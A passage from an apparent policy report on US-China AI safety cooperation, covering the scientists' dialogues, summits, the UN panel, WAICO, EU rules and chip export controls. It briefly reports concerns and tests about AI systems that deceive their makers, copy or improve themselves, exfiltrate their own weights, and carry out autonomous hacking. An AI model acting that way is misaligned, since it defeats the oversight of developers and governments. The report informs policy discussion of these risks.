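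The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities doesn't reflect an important difference between American and Chinese approaches. American documents focused on how much easier a model would make it to build a weapon. A Chinese state think tank tested models on hazardous chemicals under content security, alongside gambling and pornography, and measured whether a model said something forbidden. Two teams could therefore agree to cooperate on chemical risks and find that they were measuring different things. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft standard but removed the mention from a later draft. The difference has probably narrowed, because China's 2025 framework treats knowledge about weapons as a serious risk.

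The American half of the comparison is now dated. Federal agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from the Biden executive order that President Trump revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that dialogue is not necessarily most useful where countries already agree. Two countries that fully agree on the need for reliable software, for example, may have little to discuss.

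Their recommendations divide the work by how sensitive it is. Governments would discuss how to test for dangers to national security and how to keep powerful models from terrorists. International standards bodies would deal with reliability and other ordinary product safety issues. Companies would work on labels for AI-generated content, and unofficial dialogues would explore newer ideas, such as using AI systems to test other AI systems.

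### What the United States told Moscow about nuclear locks

Supporters of sharing often cite the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from exploding until someone enters a code. In 1962 the Kennedy administration was only starting to fit these locks to its own weapons in Europe. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes a plan by Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, for a crash programme to fit them.

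The case for telling the Soviet Union about the lock was that an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans as surely as a deliberate one. But explaining the lock might help an enemy defeat it, and American law strictly protected information about nuclear weapon design.

In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly in the hope that Soviet officials would take up the idea. The known American disclosures explained what the locks were for and roughly how they worked, but did not include hardware or engineering drawings. RAND says that the United States shared the technology, and Bucknall and colleagues say that it shared "basic designs", but their source, an article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, does not document a transfer of designs. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, but it also had strong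 reasons to keep its weapons under central control, so the effect of the American disclosures is hard to judge.

This smaller version of the story is more useful for AI, because an idea can be enough when the rival has good engineers, and a description can't contain a backdoor as a finished device can. When the United States considered helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons after 2001, Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a secret off switch, The New York Times reported in 2007. A Chinese company would probably be just as suspicious of safety software from Washington, but it could build its own version from a published description.

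The Pakistani case also shows the seatbelt problem. According to RAND, American officials worried that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch. RAND adds that American and Soviet experts had been in contact before, and that the lack of such contact hindered sharing with Pakistan and China. It concludes that experts should start talking before there is anything important to share.

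Nuclear locks were in one respect easier to share than most AI safety methods, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Training on human feedback, which is a safety method, also made language models far more useful.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists have held most of these early talks as Track II dialogues, in which nobody speaks for a government. The most prominent series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), organised by the non-profit Safe AI Forum. Four computer scientists started it in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings.

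| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI risk |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Preparation for emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Urgent cooperation against AI systems that deceive their makers |
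| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks |

The best-known list is the Beijing one, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. It says that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It also rules out systems that seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by themselves or deceive their makers about any of this. The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, says the officials were enthusiastic, but officials can express enthusiasm at such a meeting without committing to anything.

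Participants at the IDAIS meeting in Venice described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country regardless of who pays for it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked governments to support AI safety institutes and independent audits. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton attended the Shanghai meeting, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. That meeting dealt with AI systems that mislead the people meant to control them.

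The London statement is much more practical. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in full. The statement predicts that within a year, people with very few resources will be able to carry out some attacks that once required a state. It calls on developers to give trusted defenders early access to models that are good at hacking, and to delay wider release if necessary, particularly for open-weight models. For biology, it recommends that developers of open-weight models remove the most hazardous material from their training data. It also calls on governments to require companies that produce DNA to screen their orders.

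### Singapore, Brookings and Fudan

More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's website. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, presents the consensus as an attempt to identify research that experts broadly agree is valuable. It divides the field into assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Each country can fund this work separately, so the consensus involves almost no capability spillover, but it may keep countries from duplicating easy projects.

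The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants are mainly former officials and scholars, and they concentrate on military uses. In 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. The glossary is useful because the governments' negotiators lack a shared vocabulary. The governments announced their incident channel in 2026 without defining an incident.

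The Safe AI Forum also co-organised a workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai on 10 March 2026. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) describes an afternoon meeting of nearly twenty experts. Emmie Hine of the Safe AI Forum offered recommendations for Chinese regulation, and Li Wenlong of Zhejiang University compared the two countries' rules on AI companions, labels and training. Others discussed types of international agreement and ways to verify them. The account reports only one result, a "preliminary consensus on follow-up actions", without describing the actions.

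Six weeks later, shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, an American group spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that the visitors found common ground on the subject.

### Did anyone act differently?

Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests are the best evidence that the dialogues influenced practice. They covered self-replication and deception, both of which were on the Beijing list. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the participants, lists people from the lab and from Anthropic among the signatories. But American testers had checked OpenAI's GPT-4 for self-replication in 2023, a year before the Beijing meeting, and the lab may have learned from them instead. The dialogues probably did more to make the subject respectable in China than to supply the tests.

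The red line on cyberattacks has not held. Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network by itself, and models from American companies broke into real systems in 2026. Developers restricted or delayed some models in response but kept building more capable ones. The signatories had proposed ways to enforce their red lines but had no power to carry them out.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 closely matched the London recommendations of four months earlier. But Anthropic had announced an early access programme for defenders ten days before the London meeting began, so the scientists were probably recommending something they had just seen a company do, and Z.ai could have copied Anthropic directly. The London advice on training data also followed earlier practice, since China's framework of September 2025 already directed developers to leave out sensitive material on weapons.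 The most ambitious London recommendation was a legal compact to replace voluntary promises on testing and delays, but the two governments have not agreed to one.

Influence on governments is even harder to trace. China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, five months after the Venice statement called for support for safety institutes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China describes the association as its counterpart to the institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. China would want an equivalent body at international meetings, which is enough to explain the launch without the Venice statement. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue may similarly have contributed to the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, but the public record doesn't show how.

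Some of the Chinese participants have access to the leadership. Xi praised Yao in a letter in June 2024, so Yao's warnings are more likely to be heard in Beijing than a foreign scientist's. That summer, *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety also rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a Concordia AI finding cited in a Jewish World Review column. The dialogues did not cause all of these changes, but the changes give the United States more to gain from an exchange than it had when the dialogues began.

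There is no known case of these meetings spreading a technique that made anyone's models more capable. Their statements set out goals and priorities, while usable methods, such as Britain's Inspect software, have spread through open publication. American fears of capability spillover are therefore a poor reason to discourage scientists from meeting, but they do justify caution about joint laboratories.

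The dialogues' main weakness is that they rely heavily on the same few people. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum was a lead author of both 2025 papers on what the rivals could discuss, and he chaired a session at Fudan. Bengio co-founded IDAIS and co-wrote one of the papers. Familiarity helps these people speak frankly, but most were already convinced of the danger, and few decide when a company releases a model. Concordia's workshops in Paris and Shanghai came closer to reaching the people who do, and contributed to the framework for open-weight models that Z.ai helped write.

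## Third countries and international bodies

Scientists can propose red lines for AI, but governments have to pass the laws and pay for most of the independent testing. Countries outside the US-China rivalry can do some of this themselves. Since 2023 they have tried inviting both rivals to the same meetings, funding scientific assessments that neither rival controls, and testing models from both. They have also tried setting rules for anyone who sells AI in their markets, the only one of these measures that binds developers.

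### Four summits and who signed

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China over the objections of some British politicians. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration contained no specific commitments, but no later summit text signed by both the United States and China has been as direct about catastrophe. The next day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release.

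| Summit | Main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI impact | Signed | Signed |

The Seoul statement was the most specific of the four. Ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a chemical weapon or evading human oversight. Sixteen companies made their own commitments at the same summit.

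In Paris, the hosts moved the emphasis to access, jobs and the environment. Vice President JD Vance said that governments should put growth ahead of safety, and the United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the declaration did too little about national security.

More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mostly concerns access to AI and voluntary cooperation. The American delegation signed it while rejecting global governance of AI. China and the United States both seem willing to sign texts that commit them to little, so their signatures in 2026 are weak evidence that they have moved closer on frontier risk. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

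China and the United States have stopped endorsing the statements from a separate series of summits on military AI. Both endorsed the first in The Hague in 2023, only the United States endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed the third in Spain in February 2026.

The AI summits have been useful mainly for the work that governments start or finish in time for them. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes around the Bletchley meeting, where governments also commissioned a scientific report. China launched its own safety association around the Paris summit.

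### A scientific report that both can read

That commission became the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well known safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each.

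Around 30 governments nominated experts to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the content. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for the first edition. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, two founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, were senior advisers. Because Chinese scientists could object before publication, it is harder for Beijing to dismiss the report as American propaganda.

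The United States backed the first edition of the report but declined to back the second. China remained on the panel, and American scientists still helped write the second edition. The report can therefore continue to inform researchers and companies in both countries, but it can no longer serve as a statement of facts that both governments accept.

### The safety institutes and China's counterpart

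At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to form a network of safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced models. Ten members met in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

The members run joint tests because small choices in how a test is run can change the result. A model may fail a hacking task on its first attempt and succeed on its tenth, or refuse a request in English and comply in another language. In July 2025 the network tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information and how well they could hack, and compared how members ran the tests. That December it took a more technical name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

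China has never been a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. The network's founders were mostly American allies, and China had no comparable institute when it started. China's counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and state research academies. The Carnegie Endowment found that the association mainly represents China abroad. Much of China's testing takes place elsewhere, for example at Shanghai AI Lab, so foreign testers who want to compare results also need contact with the labs that do the testing.

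The network could still invite Chinese testers to a meeting on measurement alone, such as how many attempts a model should get. Shanghai AI Lab already uses Britain's Inspect software, so the two sides would share a tool.

An outside test is also useful when the United States and China disagree about a model, as CAISI and DeepSeek did over V4. Anyone can download the weights of a leading Chinese model and test it without permission. Testers need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic to examine their models properly, which Britain has obtained through agreements with the companies. A country without such agreements can therefore check China's claims about its own models much more thoroughly than America's.

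Britain's results may not persuade Beijing, because Britain is a close American ally and tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. A similar result from Singapore or Brazil might be more persuasive.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on how to govern it. The panel's 40 experts summarise existing research every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

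The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six or seven years over each assessment, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summary. The AI panel doesn't need such approval. Developing countries wanted light government guidance and more say over who sat on the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep large technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 experts work mainly for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments left the panel's rules of procedure vague because they couldn't agree on them.

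When governments must approve a report line by line, any of them can soften a finding, but a government that has approved a finding can't easily disown it later. The UN's AI panel doesn't need this approval, so it publishes faster, but either the United States or China can ignore its findings. In February 2026, before the panel began work, the General Assembly appointed its experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel still includes two American and two Chinese experts.

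Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and covers seven areas, including AI science, economics, security and child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time policymakers have clear evidence of a danger. Bengio added that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI is growing, and that scientists cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm.

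Governments, companies and academics discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The agenda included human oversight, international cooperation and the gap between countries with and without advanced AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities.

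The participants met to exchange views, and under the UN resolution the co-chairs write a summary rather than negotiate commitments. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. The dialogue moves to New York in 2027.

China and the United States can cooperate at the UN when little is at stake. In March 2024 China co-sponsored a non-binding American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and that July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one, also non-binding, on helping poorer countries develop AI skills.

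### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China still calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, but it has also set up its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva dialogue ended, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Guterres attended the ceremony. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he later called the organisation a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi launched in 2023.

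Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 signatories. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that no major Western democracy was among the founders. India also stayed out. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) gives security concerns as a possible reason and warns that the decision could leave India isolated.

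WAICO will not fully exist in law until three countries have ratified its agreement. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, the first of the 38 to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. The agreement then needed two more ratifications. Magliveras worries that if few others follow, an organisation meant for the world could start work with three members.

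Addressing AI risks is one of WAICO's four stated purposes, according to Magliveras. The others are developing AI for everyone's benefit, expanding cooperation, and closing the gap in access. Its functions would include matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, training people, aligning technical standards, and supporting open-source software. It covers only civilian AI. None of the functions he lists involves inspecting a model or delaying its release.

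Each member has one vote on the Council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. At least 26 of the 38 members must attend, and if only 26 attend and all of them vote, 18 votes are enough to pass a decision, so China could be outvoted. But Anna Sytnik (2026), a Russian expert on the BRICS group of emerging economies, doubts in the newspaper Kommersant that formally equal votes give members equal influence, because a few countries control the models, computing power and data. She asks whether WAICO will help its members build technology or just widen China's influence.

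WAICO's members pay according to a scale, but its Council may also accept money from companies and individuals if this doesn't distort the organisation's aims. A Chinese developer could therefore help fund the body that aligns its customers' technical standards. WAICO would need strict rules on conflicts of interest to be credible on safety.

*China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the alliance's guiding idea to "digital sovereignty", the principle that each country may choose its own path in technology. The principle appeals to governments that resent American pressure, but it also constrains what the alliance can do about frontier risk, because any member can cite it to oppose a common limit on dangerous models.

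Washington has treated WAICO as a rival bloc. In August the US government drafted a letter to 35 partner countries that had signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, or to a related statement on AI. The letter would tell them that they could not also join China's framework (Stanciuc 2026, *Pax Silica*). The government had not sent it when Reuters reported on it (Diarra 2026, *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*). Kenya belongs to the safety institute network and also signed the Shanghai agreement, so it could carry testing methods from one group to the other. An ultimatum like the draft's would discourage other countries from joining both groups.

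### European rules for every developer

The European Union has more direct power over frontier developers than any of these bodies, because it can fine them. The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.

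The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the paperwork for ordinary models but not from these duties.

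The threshold treats both countries equally on paper, but efficient Chinese models can slip under it. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text the model learns from. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

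That is a third of the threshold, although V3 competed with leading American models of its day. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities, and may need to do so more often if developers keep getting more capability from each operation.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the law. The first signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and none of the leading Chinese developers signed. Developers that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do. The code seems to have influenced at least some non-signatories, judging by DeepSeek's list of four risks.

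The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. These deadlines are too long for the reports to serve as emergency warnings, but the reports could eventually give the AI Office a record of incidents from both the United States and China, which neither government has.

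Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are a serious threat to a company with many European customers, but less so to one that publishes its weights and earns its money in China. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, for example, Italians could still download the model. A developer can also exclude Europe in its licence. The Commission's guidelines then treat a business that builds the model into a European product as the provider, though that business may know little about how the developer trained it.

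Despite these gaps, the EU can make American and Chinese companies answer the same questions without any agreement between their governments. If the companies find it cheaper to keep one set of safety procedures for all their customers, the European rules will also protect people outside the EU.

### Singapore as a host

Singapore has much less market power than Europe, but its good relations with both China and the United States let it host Chinese scientists and run tests with American officials. It hosted the 2025 conference that produced the Singapore Consensus on safety research. Its safety institute, at Nanyang Technological University, belongs to the international network of such institutes and receives about S$10 million a year.

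Singapore's record in defence diplomacy shows that a host can make it easier for willing rivals to meet, but can't make an unwilling government talk. Meeting at a conference there is politically easier than travelling to the other's capital. The American and Chinese defence ministers met on the margins of Singapore's annual Shangri-La Dialogue in 2022 and 2024. In 2023 the Chinese minister attended but refused to meet his American counterpart.

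Singapore could host meetings on AI for technical staff rather than ministers. The staff could, for example, run the same harmless test on the same open-weight model and compare results, though even this would be new for the two governments.

### Norms, delay and influence

Supporters of broad bodies hope that repeated meetings and reports will make certain precautions normal, just as other countries' efforts made notices of missile launches normal. There is some evidence of this in AI. Z.ai and Concordia's framework for open-weight models cites both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. The panel's warning about evidence arriving too late also closely follows the "evidence dilemma" in the first edition of that report, which Bengio chairs. These bodies do help spread ideas, although many of the ideas spread through a few well-connected scientists.

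Speed is a more serious problem for international AI assessments than it was for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 about two weeks after the UN's AI panel published its preliminary report. An annual assessment can still explain how to think about dangerous abilities, but governments need national testers to tell them which models have those abilities now.

Other critics fear that China will use broad international bodies effectively. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that as Beijing's approach spreads, Chinese companies will be able to export their models more easily and American companies will face higher costs. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute warns of a "tech trap", in which countries come to depend on Chinese models, training, standards and infrastructure together. Basu (2026),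 in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees Beijing moving beyond infrastructure and technical standards to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance.

These critics' concern about WAICO is reasonable, since one of its functions is to match suppliers with buyers and China is its largest supplier. But the United States also wants other countries to adopt its products and practices, and it gives up influence when it opposes a UN panel or declines to back a scientific report. Customers are also less dependent on the developer of an open-weight model than on the supplier of a data centre or telephone network, because they can run a downloaded model without the developer's permission.

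WAICO may well spread Chinese AI effectively while doing little to restrain frontier developers. Its members would then have a practical interest in safety, because they would be running many of the models. They could ask WAICO to require published test results on hacking and biological misuse before it matches a supplier with a buyer. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes that the Council can grant observer status, which might let outside testers advise on such a rule.

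Limits on training the most capable models depend mainly on the United States and China, and adding dozens of other governments to that negotiation would slow it down. But to protect against models that anyone can download, every country where people run them needs secure computer networks, people who can test the models, and companies that check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. International bodies with broad membership can help provide all of these without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

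## Export controls and their effect on coordination

The United States and China were restricting what they sold to each other while other countries were building bodies meant to include both. American export controls have limited China's supply of AI chips since October 2022. China has responded with controls on minerals and, in October 2026, a draft list of AI technologies. These measures affect how far apart the two countries are in the AI race and how each interprets what the other says about safety.

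### How the American controls work

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The US government can still control their sale because American law covers many foreign-made goods produced with American software or tools, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses both. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules.

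BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some weaker chips.

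Other rules cover the machines that make chips. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship one to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some less advanced equipment.

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Chinese company iFlytek rented restricted Nvidia chips through cloud providers. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to address this practice, the Remote Access Security Act. Wise (2026), a trade lawyer, expected the bill to bring closer scrutiny of cloud companies with foreign users.

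BIS then acted under existing law. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million across linked data centres, or about 760 H200 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 TPP each).

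This threshold is low for training, but some models could still be trained under it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips roughly as fast as the H200. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips, though today's leading models need far more computing power.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, and so are recommendation systems for shops and social media, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

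### From the first controls to the H200

| Date | What the two governments did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricted the best AI chips and the tools for making them |
| October 2023 | The US restricted the slower versions that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | The US restricted fast memory for AI chips; China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025 | The US required a licence for Nvidia's H20; China required licences for seven rare earths |
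| July–August 2025 | The US let H20 sales resume; Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about backdoors |
| September–October 2025 | The US extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed companies; China announced much wider rare earth controls |
| November 2025 | Both sides suspended their autumn measures for a year |
| December 2025 | President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China |
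| October 2026 | China drafted controls on 23 AI technologies |
| November 2026 | The US restricted remote access; China extended its rare earth suspension by two months |

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls the 2022 controls a landmark in US-China relations. But the controls had a large loophole. A chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security relied too heavily on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone whose Chinese-made processor was more advanced than the controls were meant to allow.

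After BIS tightened the limits, Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below them. It has about 15 percent of the H200's processing power, but its memory is fast enough to run trained models well. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then let them resume that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

The H200 decision was far more generous. By the Beijing summit in May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* lists four conditions: sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales, an independent American laboratory had to check each shipment, buyers had to promise not to use the chips for military purposes, and the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue.

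None of these chips had reached the approved buyers by then. AsiaOne reported that in November Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" and said they were trying to build their own chips and were probably many years behind. Lizzi Lee argues in DigiChina's forum that Beijing deliberately delayed the purchases because security officials feared becoming dependent on American technology, although Chinese AI companies wanted the chips.

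If the ten companies had bought their full allowance, they would have received 750,000 H200s. At 40 percent of peak speed, one company's 75,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about four days. China's shortage of computing power is therefore partly its own government's choice. American critics of the sales still have a point, because Beijing could decide to use the licences later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales would help China build better frontier models and that the licence conditions are hard to enforce.

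### China's rare earths and its draft list for AI

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and electronics. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strongest magnets for electric cars and missiles. In October 2025, China added five more and extended its controls to goods made abroad. A foreign manufacturer could need China's permission if controlled Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1 percent of a product's value, a rule that Geopolitechs compares to American export controls.

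Ten days before that announcement, BIS had extended its restrictions to any company at least half-owned by companies on its lists. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* sets out this sequence. But ten days is a short time to write rules as detailed as Beijing's, so Beijing had probably prepared them earlier and was waiting for an occasion to issue them.

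Trump and Xi then agreed to the one-year truce. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October measures to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension never covered the licences for the original seven metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A separate suspension for other critical minerals runs until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

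China's draft controls on AI, published on 16 October, are more relevant to safety. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, describes two levels:

- **Prohibited:** the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure.
- **Restricted:** models with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or with certain world-leading abilities.

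China's commerce ministry said the controls would help prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control". The controls do not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app, or to technology that is already public, and exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

If the final rules treat the first publication of a model's weights as an export, Beijing could check its strongest open-weight models before release. Kimi K3 and Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5 are both above the 2-trillion-parameter mark. Such a check could address one of the greatest American worries about Chinese AI without a concession from Washington. But parameter count is a poor measure of danger, because a smaller model can be better at hacking than a larger one. The ministry may also care more about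 losing technology to foreigners than about what criminals do with it.

The United States has also briefly restricted access to finished models. Chan reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restrictions.

### Distillation and Chinese models in America

Developers routinely distil their own models, using a large model's answers to train a smaller, cheaper one. American companies object when a competitor secretly distils their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Three US agencies followed in September with their accusation against six Chinese companies.

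Distillation weakens chip controls because a developer can train its model on a leading model's answers, which takes less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. Its effect on safety is less clear. The new model can acquire dangerous skills without the filters and account checks that surround the original. But if the original refuses dangerous requests and the developer keeps those refusals in the training data, the new model can learn to refuse too.

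American companies now block suspicious accounts and reveal less of their models' written reasoning. These defences protect their lead, but hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for outside researchers, including Chinese ones, to study how the models behave.

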